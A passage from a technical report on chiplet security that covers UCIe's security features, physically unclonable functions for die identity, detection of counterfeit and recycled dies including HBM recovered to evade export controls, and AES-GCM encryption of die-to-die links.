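| Early firmware download and priority packets | Available since version 3.0, absent from older dies that version 3.0 must still work with |
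| Proof of a die's identity and firmware | Left to other standards, such as SPDM |
| Encryption of data between dies | Left to the protocol that runs over the link |

DMTF (2023), the publisher of SPDM, describes UCIe as relying on existing standards for security. DMTF and the UCIe Consortium planned to define how to send MCTP, a DMTF message format that can carry SPDM, over the UCIe sideband. That would give dies a common way to authenticate each other, but integrators would still have to require it.

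The encryption available on a UCIe link depends on its protocol. Two dies that use PCIe or CXL, a related protocol for sharing memory, can use the encryption defined for those protocols if both dies implement it. UCIe leaves support for streaming protocols to the vendor, so a link between two compute dies that uses a streaming protocol has only the encryption its designer adds.

*Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures* (Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter, 2025), published on the consortium's own website, says that UCIe 3.0 and earlier versions introduced support for AES encryption. This conflicts with the consortium's statement about version 2.0, and Das Sharma's description of version 3.0 includes no encryption feature. The three engineers, who work for Cadence and Synopsys, may be counting encryption in the protocols above UCIe. They also present emergency shutdown as a response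 to suspicious behaviour, whereas Das Sharma describes it only as a response to heat.

### Products and related standards

There is little public evidence of products that use these functions. Dixit and Negi say that customers have used their Siemens test software on several multi-die projects, including some with different management roles, but name no product. Mannan wrote in April 2026 that Cadence's test support for UCIe management was still evolving. Cadence's chiplet framework (Cadence, 2025) uses UCIe for the main connection but uses separate event signals and I3C, a simple two-wire bus, for security and control. None of these firms identifies a shipping accelerator that uses UCIe's access control.

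Secure-IC's *Integrated Secure Element for Chiplet* advertises a circuit block with secure boot, a hardware root of trust and an encrypted channel over UCIe. Chip firms would license the block and build it into their own dies. Secure-IC says the block follows the requirements of Arm's Chiplet System Architecture, which covers more of the system than UCIe does. Arm distinguishes types of chiplet, such as compute and hub, and specifies their interfaces, including debug access for some types. A package could use both standards, with UCIe providing the link and Arm's architecture defining what the dies at each end do.

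The Open Compute Project has a similar document, the Foundational Chiplet System Architecture. The programme of ICCC, a conference on security certification, mentions it alongside a draft protection profile for chiplet systems. A protection profile sets out security requirements that a laboratory can test a product against, and the draft addresses corrupted firmware and physical attacks between dies. Keysight's *UCIe Test Enablement* (2024) outlines UCIe's own compliance programme, which concentrates on signal quality and data transfer, so a die could pass those tests without a root of trust.

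## Can manufacturing variation identify a die, and who keeps the reference data?

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns random manufacturing variation in the silicon into a response specific to one device. This response can serve as the secret behind a die's identity, so factory equipment need not supply one. Even neighbouring dies on a wafer differ slightly, and the foundry cannot choose how. A PUF can also measure the connection between two dies, which a stored key cannot do.

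### Memory cells and races

A memory-based PUF uses ordinary static memory (SRAM). Each memory cell contains two circuits that push each other towards opposite values. When the power comes on, tiny differences between the cell's transistors determine whether it settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time, so the power-up pattern of a block of memory works as a fingerprint. Synopsys, which sells such PUFs for chiplets, says a basic identity needs only 0.2 kilobytes of SRAM. The PUF works even on dies without permanent storage.

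A delay-based PUF compares the travel times of signals along paths designed to be identical. In an arbiter PUF, two copies of a signal race through a chain of switches, and an arbiter circuit at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which arrives first. A string of input bits, called the challenge, sets the switches, so each challenge tests a different pair of paths. A ring-oscillator PUF compares the frequencies of two loops designed to be identical.

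An SRAM block has one fixed response, while an arbiter PUF with 64 switches accepts $2^{64}$ challenges. Researchers call the first kind weak and the second strong, but these names refer only to the number of challenges.

### Enrolment and two distances

Someone has to measure the PUF once, usually at the factory, and store the response or data derived from it, a step called enrolment. In the field, the die repeats the measurement and a verifier compares the result with the enrolled data. Noise flips a few bits each time, so the verifier counts how many bits differ (the Hamming distance).

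Uniqueness is the average share of bits that differ between two devices' responses to the same challenge. The ideal is 50%, which is what independent random bits would give. Reliability is the share of bits that stay the same when one device repeats a measurement, ideally 100%. With 256-bit responses, 50% uniqueness and 98% reliability, a genuine die would differ from its enrolled response by about 5 bits and a different die by about 128. A threshold near the midpoint easily separates the two.

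### From a noisy response to a stable key

One wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless. If each bit has a 2% chance of being wrong, all 128 bits of a key are right only about 7.5% of the time ($0.98^{128}$).

The simplest remedy is a repetition code. At enrolment the die picks a random key bit, say 1, and writes it five times. It then combines the result with five response bits, say 10110, using exclusive-or ($\oplus$), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ:

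$$11111 \oplus 10110 = 01001$$

The die stores 01001 as helper data and forgets the key bit. At the next start-up it reads 10010, with one bit wrong, and combines that with the helper data:

$$10010 \oplus 01001 = 11011$$

Four of the five bits are 1, so the die takes 1 as the key bit. The method tolerates two wrong bits in each group of five, and longer groups tolerate more.

| Response bits per key bit | Response bits for a 128-bit key | Chance that the key is wrong |
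|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 92% |
| 5 | 640 | 1% |
| 11 | 1,408 | 1 in 290,000 |

Practical designs use more efficient codes, but they too need extra response bits to make the key stable. Heat changes the transistors' behaviour temporarily and ageing changes it permanently, so the designer has to plan for the hottest, oldest die. If the error rate rose from 2% to 10%, the eleven-bit code would produce a wrong key about 4% of the time.

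Helper data does not have to be secret, but it does reveal some information about the response. Anyone who reads the helper data 01001 can work out that the response was either 10110 or its opposite, 01001. If the memory produces 0s and 1s equally often, both are equally likely and the key bit stays hidden. If it favours 1s, 10110 is more likely, so the key bit is more likely to be 1.

### Learning a PUF from samples

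An arbiter PUF with 64 switches has an enormous number of challenges but only about 65 unknown quantities. Each switch gives one signal a small lead over the other, and the leads add up. For $n$ switches and challenge bits $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the final lead is

$$\Delta(c) = w_{n+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\varphi_i(c), \qquad \varphi_i(c) = \prod_{j=i}^{n} (1-2c_j)$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on the delays in that die. Each $\varphi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, because a crossed switch swaps the two signals and reverses the sign of the delay difference accumulated so far. The response is the sign of $\Delta$.

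In a modelling attack, someone collects pairs of challenges and responses and estimates the weights with logistic regression. The resulting program can predict the responses to new challenges, so it can impersonate the die. Designers counter this by combining several chains, hashing the challenges and responses, or limiting how many pairs anyone can collect. A memory-based PUF gives an attacker no pattern to extrapolate, but a single leak of its response exposes the whole secret.

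### Measuring the connection between two dies

A PUF inside one die gives the same response after someone moves that die to another package. Deric and Holcomb, in *Know Time to Die* (2022), instead measure signals that travel from one die to another across the interposer. Replacing either die or the interposer should change the result, much as cutting into a PUF enclosure changes its response.

This method requires trusting only the receiving die. The neighbouring die sends a known pattern, and the receiver samples each wire with a clock that it can shift in steps of about 14 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If it samples too early, it misses a rising signal and reads 0. The wire's delay is the clock shift at which the receiver would miss half of the rising signals. Die-to-die links already contain adjustable clocks for lining up data, so the method adds little circuitry.

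A slow clock path would make all the wires look slow. Each PUF cell therefore uses the difference in delay between two neighbouring wires, which cancels most effects they share. The prototype's 288 wires form 144 cells.

Deric and Holcomb tested the idea on 20 commercial Xilinx FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reconfigure, which they rented through Amazon's cloud. Each FPGA has three dies on a passive interposer. To compare two measurements, they added up the differences over all 144 cells, which gives a distance in picoseconds instead of bits.

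| Compared measurements | Average distance | Extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip, two readings | 68 ps | 124 ps at most |
| Two different chips | 848 ps | 686 ps at least |

Curves fitted to these data give a probability of $2.3 \times 10^{-24}$ that a threshold of about 150 picoseconds would wrongly accept or reject a chip. Twenty chips form only 190 pairs, which is too few to support a number that small. The wide gap between the two groups is better evidence.

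These tests compared different chips and did not include a die swap. Different chips differ in both dies and in the interposer, whereas a swap might change only the sending die and its bumps, producing a smaller distance between fingerprints. When the researchers sent signals along the same wires in the opposite direction, the new fingerprint correlated only weakly with the old one, so much of the variation probably comes from transistors at the ends of the wires. That is encouraging for detecting swaps, but it does not separate the sender's contribution from the receiver's.

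The method also cannot detect a die substituted by the packaging house before enrolment, because the receiver can take its first measurement only after assembly and would record the substitute as genuine. In the example accelerator, the method would be most useful against an owner who replaces the security chiplet in the field, but only if a compute die does the measuring. If the security chiplet did it, replacing that chiplet would also remove the check.

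*ChipletQuake* (2025) points out another limit, that the two dies may have no direct signal connection. If the security chiplet were linked only to the input/output die, the integrator would have to add wires to each compute die. Interest in the idea still continues. MITRE, a US research organisation that had supported Deric and Holcomb's work, records a patent dated June 2026 in *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026).

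### Heat, age and probes

To test the effect of heat, Deric and Holcomb filled each die with 38,400 oscillators that only wasted power. The temperature rose by about 25°C and the average delay by 3.7%. Some wires slowed twice as much as others, so taking differences between wires did not cancel the effect. Readings from the same chip at very different temperatures differed almost as much as readings from different chips do under normal conditions. The drift was close to linear, and the researchers removed most of it by scaling each wire's expected change to the average change over all the wires, which the receiver can do without a thermometer.

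The ageing test ran for about three hours, half of it at 50°C. Wires held at 0 between measurements drifted no differently from wires held at 1. This is weak evidence that the fingerprint would stay stable in an accelerator that runs hot for years, and an integrator would want a much longer test before relying on a fingerprint check that could lock a customer out.

A probe on a wire adds capacitance and slows the signal. Deric and Holcomb estimate a slowdown of about 4%, or 27 picoseconds on a typical wire in their prototype, but they did not test this with probes. A change that large would be obvious in a single cell, where repeat readings differ by only about half a picosecond. But it would raise the total difference over 144 cells only from about 68 to 95 picoseconds, well below the 150-picosecond threshold. To detect probes, a receiver therefore has to check each cell as well as the total.

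### A race inside the interposer

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) places the whole PUF in the interposer, which has a grid of switches that can change the routes between chiplets after manufacture. Two signals take neighbouring routes of equal length through the grid, and an arbiter at the edge records which arrives first. Each stable race gives one bit, and the interposer hashes 256 bits into a digest that identifies it. One flipped bit would change the digest, so the design repeats each race, takes a majority vote, and discards races that are too close.

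The design can also check for altered wiring. A controller sets both routes to their slowest configuration, then speeds up the slower route one switch at a time until its signal arrives first. Unaltered pairs of routes should need similar numbers of steps, so an unusually high or low count suggests a hidden delay. Tashdid and colleagues say the check needs no external reference, although they also store the enrolled counts in the designer's repository.

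All the delay stages are in the interposer, so swapping a chiplet may not change the digest. To authenticate the chiplets too, the scheme has each one hash its own secret identity together with the digest at enrolment. A chiplet's proof of identity still depends on a stored secret, which the PUF ties to one interposer. Deric and Holcomb's method measures the dies' own transistors, so it gives more direct evidence of a swap.

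InterPUF exists only as circuit code and simulations. In simulations of five chips, uniqueness was 46% and reliability 98%. The added routing and PUF circuitry take up at most 0.23% of the area of the designs tested, but the smallest design is a processor of only a third of a square millimetre. The percentage also leaves out the cost of an active interposer. The example accelerator's passive interposer could not hold any of these circuits, and Tashdid and colleagues say reconfigurable interposers are still a research topic.

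Their modelling attack is not convincing either. They trained logistic regression on 8,000 challenge-response pairs, and it predicted 47% of new responses correctly, no better than guessing. But logistic regression is a simple linear model, and it cannot represent the way the simulated PUF combines its four or more arbiter chains. It barely fitted even its training data, which suggests it was the wrong tool. An attacker would try models designed for combined chains, and the test does not show how those would perform.

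### Who keeps the reference data?

A verifier that compares PUF responses needs a record of the correct ones. According to MIT News' *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure*, a server usually stores this record. An attacker who copies it, or a dishonest integrator who already has it, can build a device that gives the right answers without the genuine silicon. For an arbiter PUF, they can also use the record to train a modelling attack.

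Deric and Holcomb avoid a central record by keeping the first measurement inside the receiving die. An outside party then has to trust that die's report.

Public-key cryptography also removes the need for a secret record. A die can derive its private key from the PUF, so the verifier needs only the die's certificate. Synopsys presents this combination as the strongest level of authentication for its products. It suits a large compute die with a root of trust such as Caliptra, but the signature circuits may require too many resources for very small chiplets.

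### Comparing secrets without revealing them

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs while each learns nothing beyond the agreed output. A chiplet with a secret signature (an identifying string of bits, not a digital signature) and a verifier with the expected value can use this to check whether the two match without showing them to each other.

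One way to do this is with a garbled circuit. The verifier writes the comparison as a network of logic gates and chooses two random labels for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. It encrypts each gate's table so that anyone with one label for each input can decrypt only the correct output label. The chiplet receives the encrypted tables and the labels for the verifier's bits. It gets the labels for its own bits by oblivious transfer, in which the receiver picks one of two items and the sender does not learn which. The chiplet works through the gates, handling only random labels, and returns the final label, which the verifier translates into yes or no.

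*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) applies garbling to chiplets. It assumes throughout that the packaging foundry is untrusted, and in some cases that the chiplet vendors or the integrator are too. Each vendor builds a signature circuit, a garbling circuit and a hash circuit into its chiplet. The chiplet masks its signature with random labels, hashes the result and sends the hash to a chiplet made by the integrator, which checks it against the vendor's reference. The package then saves the hash in permanent memory and compares it with a new one at every start.

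The random labels are supposed to stop an attacker from replaying an old answer. If the chiplet chooses new labels at each start, the hash should change and no longer match the saved one, but if it reuses the old labels, a recorded answer would work. Tashdid and colleagues do not explain how the design avoids this problem. The final check also runs on a chiplet that they assume to be trustworthy, even when its maker is dishonest.

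The same three researchers address that weakness in *AuthenTree* by dividing the check among several of the integrator's chiplets. These first authenticate one another, then jointly check the rest. If a chiplet fails, a different group checks it again, over different wires where possible, to distinguish a bad die from a bad connection. Dividing the check helps if an attacker has corrupted one of the integrator's chiplets, but much less if the integrator itself is dishonest, because it supplied all the chiplets that do the checking.

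| Scheme | Area added to a chiplet | Power added to a chiplet | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-SiP | 1.2–7.9% | 2.1–34% | 160–192 clock cycles |
| AuthenTree | 0.5–2.0% | 0.1–1.8% | 96 clock cycles |
| InterPUF | 0.5–2.0% | 0.1–1.8% | 5–30 microseconds |

The researchers estimated the area and power with design software and a 14-nanometre cell library, and none of the three schemes exists in silicon. The highest percentages come from the smallest test processor. On a large compute die the overhead would be negligible, since AuthenTree needs about 0.007 square millimetres, roughly 3% of the area of a Caliptra block.

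AuthenTree saves power by replacing garbling with plain hashing. A hash can hide a long random signature from an eavesdropper, but hashing alone is not multi-party computation. The design also splits secrets into shares among the integrator's chiplets, but the reported overhead is for the hash circuit, with no separate figure for the secret sharing.

InterPUF again uses garbled circuits, with the interposer as verifier. Its area figures for each chiplet are almost identical to AuthenTree's, so they probably leave out the circuits that would process the garbled tables. Those tables total 0.6 to 1 megabyte per check, which explains the longer time.

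InterPUF also assumes that the parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. A malicious interposer could instead garble a different circuit whose output reveals the chiplet's secret, and the chiplet cannot detect this in the basic form of the protocol. Stronger protocols can prevent this attack but have more overhead.

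### Two dies with one fingerprint

In February 2026, Lee, Jung and colleagues at MIT presented a method for creating a shared fingerprint in two neighbouring dies while both are still part of the same wafer (*Self-Programmable Twin PUFs Via Photovoltaic Energy Harvesting During The Pre-Wafer-Dicing Stage*). The dies can later authenticate each other directly, without an outside record.

The fingerprint comes from transistors along the boundary between the two dies, connected across it by metal wires. An LED shines on the wafer, and light-sensitive circuits use its energy to put a high voltage on the transistors until one breaks down. Manufacturing variation determines which one fails first. The circuit then forces the opposite outcome in the other die, so each breakdown leaves a pair of opposite bits, one in each die. Cutting the wafer separates the pairs.

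The MIT team built its twin chips on a 65-nanometre process. Tidwell (2026), in *MIT Pioneers Two-Chip Authentication to Secure Cryptographic Schemes*, reports that each chip had 1,024 cells and that twins matched in 98.4% of them on average. About 16 cells would therefore disagree, which error correction can handle. Unrelated chips differed in about half of their bits, and the cells themselves had an error rate of 0.4%.

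Twin dies are intended for small paired devices, such as a sensor pill and the patch that receives its data. They could in principle bind a compute die to its security chiplet, but both would have to come from the same wafer, which rules out buying the security chiplet from another firm or making it on an older, cheaper process. Pairing also wastes good dies whose twins fail testing. If 90% of dies work and failures are independent, both dies work in only 81% of pairs.

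The foundry also becomes more important because it handles both copies before they are separated. In MIT News, Ruonan Han, one of the senior researchers, describes creating shared keys in "trusted semiconductor foundries". The method removes the database that an integrator could leak, but a foundry could recreate it by recording the fingerprints before cutting the wafer.

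## How are counterfeit, recycled and substituted dies detected?

A die with a valid key or a matching PUF response can still be the wrong die for a package, because it may have failed its factory tests or spent five years in another server. Tashdid and colleagues write that their authentication scheme, SAFE-SiP, verifies where a chiplet came from, and that detecting a compromised one is beyond its scope. *AuthenTree* likewise leaves the search for trojans to separate tests. An integrator therefore needs physical tests and supply records as well as identity checks.

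### Which bad dies pass an identity check?

| Type of die | What happened | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | Someone copied the design and had it made without permission | No, unless the cloner also copied a key |
| Overproduced | The foundry made more dies than the designer ordered | Yes, if the foundry can get certificates for the extra dies |
| Remarked | A seller passed off a low-grade die as a better one | Yes, unless the certificate states the grade |
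| Out-of-specification | The die failed a test but reached the market anyway | Yes, if it received its certificate before it failed |
| Recycled | Someone took the die out of a used product and sold it as new | Yes |
| Substituted | Someone put another die in place of the intended one | Yes, if it is a genuine die of the same model and the verifier accepts any such die |

Overproduced dies are the hardest to catch in a laboratory, because they have the same design, process and age as the legitimate ones. The designer can catch them by issuing one certificate for each die it ordered, which leaves the surplus dies without certificates. But a foundry that runs the signing equipment unsupervised can certify the surplus dies too.

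A substituted die may belong to any of the other categories, or it may be a good die from another package. In the example accelerator, a security chiplet from a second accelerator would have a genuine key, so the compute dies would accept it unless they were configured to accept only one particular chiplet's certificate.

### Electrical tests and signs of wear

An electrical tester touches the die's contact pads with fine probes, applies known inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. It also measures leakage current and the highest clock speed at which the die works. The test takes seconds to minutes, and factories already run it on every die to find manufacturing defects, so using it against counterfeits adds little cost. It catches crude clones and many remarked or out-of-specification dies.

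Recycled dies are harder to find this way because transistors slow down only slightly with use. Suppose new dies of one model vary by 10% in speed and five years of use slows each by 4%. A used die that started out fast would still be faster than many new ones.

An on-die ageing sensor avoids this problem by comparing the die with itself. It has two identical ring oscillators, one that runs whenever the die has power and a spare that runs only during tests. Manufacturing variation affects both in nearly the same way, so the difference between their frequencies mostly reflects wear:

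$$a = 1 - \frac{f_{\text{worn}}}{f_{\text{spare}}}$$

If the spare oscillator runs at 1,000 megahertz and the other at 970, the wear $a$ is 3%. Two new oscillators might differ by 0.5% by chance, so 3% would be a clear sign of use.

The sensor is better at detecting use than at measuring how long the chip was used. In a common approximation, the slowdown grows with the sixth root of time, so one month of use causes about half as much slowdown as five years ($(1/60)^{1/6} \approx 0.5$). Measuring the slowdown 10% too high makes the estimated time 77% too high ($1.1^6 \approx 1.77$). Part of the slowdown also fades after the power goes off. A dishonest seller with access to the test controls could also run the spare until it is equally worn.

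Fuses that record operating hours prevent that trick, because nobody can restore a burnt fuse. With 64 fuses and one burnt every 1,000 hours, the record covers about seven years of operation, though a die with 900 hours of use would still look new. Sensors and fuses have to be part of the original design, so neither helps with dies that already exist.

### Looking inside the part

X-rays pass through silicon more easily than through metal, so an X-ray image shows solder bumps and larger wires. It can reveal a missing die, a broken joint or the wrong pattern of bumps, but not a substitute die with the same outline and bumps, because ordinary X-ray systems cannot resolve transistors.

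Finer detail also means a smaller field of view. If a detector 2,000 pixels wide covers a 60-millimetre package, each pixel spans 30 micrometres, which is too coarse to show bumps 40 to 50 micrometres apart clearly. At one micrometre per pixel, each image covers a square two millimetres wide, so covering the whole package takes 900 images. Building a three-dimensional picture requires views from many angles, which can take hours.

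An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound into the part, usually through water, and times the echoes. Even a thin air gap reflects almost all the sound, so the method is good at finding cracks and separated layers. Rough removal from an earlier package can cause such damage. A stack of 13 memory dies produces many overlapping echoes and is harder to read than a single die.

Electron microscopes can show circuit details as small as a few nanometres, but a laboratory has to strip the die layer by layer, which destroys it and can take weeks. Comparing the images with the original layout can expose a clone or an altered design.

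Destructive tests can be run only on a sample of dies, so they suit common frauds but not rare ones. If 10% of a batch is bad, a random sample of 20 dies has an 88% chance of including at least one bad die. If one die in 10,000 is bad, the chance is only 0.2%.

| Test | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Rough time per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical test | Faulty and misgraded dies | Overproduced dies, light wear | Seconds to minutes |
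| Ageing sensor | Recycled dies | Bad dies that nobody has used | Under a second |
| X-ray | Broken joints, wrong bump patterns | Substitutes with the same outline | Minutes to hours |
| Acoustic microscopy | Cracks and separated layers | Altered circuits | Minutes |
| Electron microscopy | Clones and altered circuits | Rare frauds, because it destroys the sample | Days to weeks |

SAE International, an engineering standards body, covers many of these methods in AS6171, a standard for testing suspected counterfeit electronics. The standard bases the choice of tests on risk, so a part bought from an unknown broker for a critical system gets more tests.

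### Tracing a die to its place on the wafer

Many factories burn into each die's fuses an identifier that gives its production lot, its wafer, and its row and column on that wafer. They also keep a wafer map of the test result at every position. An integrator can use the identifier and the map to look up a die's history without laboratory work.

Suppose a compute die reports that it came from row 31, column 12 of a certain wafer. The integrator asks the designer about that position. If the map shows a failed test, the die is out-of-specification. If it shows a lower grade than the seller claimed, someone has re-marked the die. If the die is already recorded as part of an accelerator sold three years ago, it is recycled. If another die has already reported the same position, at least one of the two is a copy.

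The lookup is inexpensive and covers nearly every category in the taxonomy, so it is the best value of these checks. But anyone who can read an identifier can copy it into a clone. The manufacturer can prevent this by putting the identifier in the die's certificate, so that a clone would also need the private key. The integrator can also remeasure the die's leakage current and compare it with the factory's figure.

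Provenance records extend a die's history beyond the factory. Each firm signs an entry when it receives or passes on a tray of dies, and a gap or an unexpected owner is grounds for suspicion. Some proposals put these entries on a shared ledger that no single firm can rewrite, but a firm can still make a false entry. Firms may also refuse to share wafer maps, because the maps reveal what proportion of their dies fail.

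### Testing after assembly

IEEE (2024) notes in a roadmap for chip packaging that testing side-by-side and stacked dies requires some access to each die. After assembly, the pads face the interposer, so the tester has to reach the dies through shared routes such as UCIe's UDA and IEEE 1838.

Two other standards work alongside these routes. IEEE 1500 defines a test wrapper around a circuit block so that a tester can isolate it, and IEEE 1687 gives tools a common way to reach built-in instruments such as ageing sensors. Tashdid and colleagues start SAFE-SiP's identity check through the IEEE 1500 wrappers, so they don't need to add a separate path for it.

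Other measurements also become less clear. When dies share a power supply, it is hard to tell which one is leaking current. Heat from one die changes the speed of its neighbours, and the metal lid interferes with X-rays and ultrasound.

Late discovery is also expensive, because the integrator may have to scrap the other 95 dies in the finished example accelerator if it finds one recycled memory stack. Thorough testing should therefore happen before assembly, but the packaging house could swap a die after the tests. To guard against this, the integrator can list every die's identifier before assembly, then read the identifiers again from the finished package and have each die that has a key sign a fresh challenge.

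### When bad dies are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose one die in 10,000 is bad, and a test catches 99% of bad dies but also flags 1% of good ones. The probability that a flagged die really is bad is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. In a million dies there are 100 bad ones, and the test flags 99 of them along with 9,999 good ones. An integrator that scrapped every flagged die would throw away about 100 good dies for each bad one.

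A second test on the flagged dies helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave 98 bad dies and 100 good ones flagged, so about half of the flagged dies would be bad. Two measurements of speed would not be independent, because a new die that happens to be slow could fail both.

The source of the dies matters as much as the quality of the test. If 10% of a broker's stock is bad, about 92% of the dies that the same single test flags are bad. Strict testing makes the most sense for parts bought outside the manufacturer's own sales channels.

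A package with more dies is more likely to trigger a false alarm. The example accelerator has 12 separately supplied parts, counting each memory stack as one. If the integrator tested all 12 after assembly with a false-alarm rate of 1% each, it would flag about 11% of entirely good packages ($1 - 0.99^{12}$).

Cryptographic checks rarely raise false alarms, because a working die almost never produces a wrong signature. Most false alarms would come from bad connections, which repeat checks like *AuthenTree*'s can rule out. The main weakness of cryptographic checks is that they miss some bad dies, especially recycled ones.

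### Memory stacks taken out of finished packages

The clearest reported case of people removing silicon from packages to reuse it involves high-bandwidth memory, which is valuable enough to justify the effort. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that memory accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

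The motive in this case is to evade export controls. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China but exempted memory that shares a package with a processor. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* notes that the package's "dominant function" must be processing. Regulators judge such packages by their processing performance, so fast memory can be exported if it is packaged with a weak processor.

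SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* alleged in April 2025 that Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese design firm, was doing this with an older generation of Samsung memory. It claimed that Chinese buyers could then desolder the stacks and suspected that the packages used weak solder to make this easy. Faraday denied breaking export rules. Its president, Steve Wang, told the *Taipei Times* that recovering HBM by desoldering was impossible.

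The Information, a technology news site, described a similar trade in newer HBM3E memory in November 2026. According to its sources, workshops in Shenzhen heat the packages, remove the memory and discard the processors. SBS News' *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?* adds that heating a stack too much or too quickly can warp or crack it, and that many attempts fail. A broker put the price at about $4,000 a stack, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier, so even a workshop that ruins many stacks could make money.

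The export exclusion is public record, but the evidence for the workshops is weaker than it looks, because the many news stories from November all go back to one report that relies heavily on anonymous dealers. TechRadar points out that the report contains no shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates. A Reuters story in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, separately describes Chinese chipmakers paying several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, which supports the reported motive but not the reported method.

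Teardowns of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator have found memory made by Samsung and SK hynix. They don't show how the memory reached China, and SemiAnalysis estimated that China had already stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks, most of them bought directly from Samsung. Two reports 18 months apart make it plausible that workshops sometimes succeed in recovering memory from packages, despite Wang's denial. Neither report establishes how much memory they recover or how long it lasts in its second package.

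Buyers of this smuggled memory presumably know what they are getting, so the trade is not in itself counterfeiting. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that brokers also sell memory taken from old Nvidia accelerators. The risk of fraud is greater with this memory because a buyer might not be able to tell it from new stock. The article also says that South Korean customs had found trade violations worth about $560 million by May 2026, more than in all of the previous year. About a third involved strategic goods, including chips exported without permission or under false declarations. These figures cover many kinds of export offence, so they can't be used to estimate how many dies on the market are counterfeit or recycled.

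If a recovered stack turned up in the example accelerator, its base die would pass an identity check because the memory is genuine. An ageing sensor, if the stack had one, could expose memory from an old accelerator but not memory from an unused decoy package. Acoustic microscopy might find heat damage in either kind. The manufacturer's sales records would be the most direct evidence, because they would show that the stack originally went to a different firm.

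## Can the traffic between dies be encrypted at full speed?

The SPDM exchange authenticates the die at each end of a link when the accelerator starts, but the dies then exchange data for months. An attacker with access to the wires can read or alter this later traffic without interfering with the SPDM exchange. Encryption circuits can run at the full speed of a die-to-die link and take up little silicon. By a rough estimate, though, they use more energy than the link itself, and few manufacturers include them.

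### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Suppose the security chiplet sends a compute die the message "run at half speed". Confidentiality means nobody tapping the wires can read the message. Integrity means the compute die can detect any change to it. Freshness means the compute die accepts it only once and only in sequence.

| Missing protection | What an attacker on the wires can do |
|---|---|
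| Confidentiality | Read the order |
| Integrity | Alter the order on its way |
| Freshness | Record yesterday's order to run at full speed and send it again today |

Encryption alone doesn't provide integrity. Many fast ciphers combine the message with a stream of random-looking bits using exclusive-or, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted message. If the code for half speed is 01 and the code for full speed is 11, an attacker can turn one into the other by flipping the first bit, without knowing the key.

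A cryptographic tag reveals a flipped bit, but it doesn't show that a message is new, because a replayed message still has a valid tag. Cryptography also can't get a message across a cut wire, but numbering the messages at least lets the receiver detect a missing message when the next one arrives.

### How AES-GCM works

AES-GCM, the usual choice for fast links, provides all three protections if the two dies number their messages. AES encrypts a 16-byte block under a secret key $K$. For each message, the dies also need a nonce $N$, a number they use only once with that key.

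The sender splits the message into blocks $P_1,\dots,P_m$. For each block it attaches a counter to the nonce and encrypts the two together, which gives a block of keystream $S_i$. It then combines the keystream with the message:

$$S_i = \mathrm{AES}_K\big(N\,\|\,(i+1)\big), \qquad C_i = P_i \oplus S_i$$

The tag comes from the encrypted blocks $C_i$. The sender computes a second key, $H$, by encrypting a block of zeros. Starting from $X_0 = 0$, it mixes in one encrypted block at a time and multiplies by $H$ in a special arithmetic on 128-bit numbers. Finally it hides the result behind one more block of AES output. Leaving out the message length and any unencrypted header, which the tag also covers, the steps are:

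$$X_i = (X_{i-1} \oplus C_i)\cdot H, \qquad T = X_m \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K\big(N\,\|\,1\big)$$

The receiver recomputes $T$ and rejects the message if the tags differ. If they match, it generates the same keystream and recovers the message with another exclusive-or.

Protection against replayed messages depends on how the dies choose $N$. If $N$ is a running count of messages, both dies know the next value without sending it. The receiver checks each tag using the current count, so a replayed message with an old tag fails.

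Using the same nonce twice is disastrous. The keystream repeats, so it cancels out when an attacker combines the two encrypted messages:

$$C_i \oplus C'_i = P_i \oplus P'_i$$

Anyone who can guess one message can then read the other. The block that hides the tag also repeats, so combining the two tags leaves an equation in which $H$ is the only unknown. Solving it reveals $H$, which is enough to forge tags, but does not reveal the AES key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a technical study of hardware for AI oversight, warn less precisely that a single reuse could reveal the secret key.

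A 64-bit count will not run out, since it lasts about 585 years at a billion messages a second. Resets are more dangerous, because a die that loses power and starts counting from zero under its old key repeats every nonce. The two dies should therefore agree on a new key at every start. Each direction of the link also needs its own key or its own range of nonces, because otherwise both dies would use the same nonces with the same key.

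### Integrity and Data Encryption

PCIe and CXL apply AES-GCM through a feature called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). The two ends authenticate each other and set up keys with SPDM. In PCIe, the sender encrypts the contents of each packet but leaves the routing information readable so switches can forward the packet. An authentication tag covers both. Each end keeps its own count of packets, so a missing, repeated or reordered packet makes the tag check fail, and the link stops accepting protected traffic.

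CXL also carries memory traffic, which is more sensitive to delay, and offers two modes. In containment mode, the receiver holds data back until it has checked the tag. In skid mode, it passes the data on at once and reports an error later if the tag is wrong. By then, the die may have acted on forged data. Skid mode can use each 12-byte tag to cover more data. One tag for every 320 bytes adds about 4% to the traffic, and one for every 8 kilobytes adds 0.15%.

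IDE could work the same way over a die-to-die link that runs PCIe or CXL on top of UCIe. UCIe corrects transmission errors below those protocols, so noise on the wires would not disrupt the counts. A streaming protocol would need its own equivalent of IDE.

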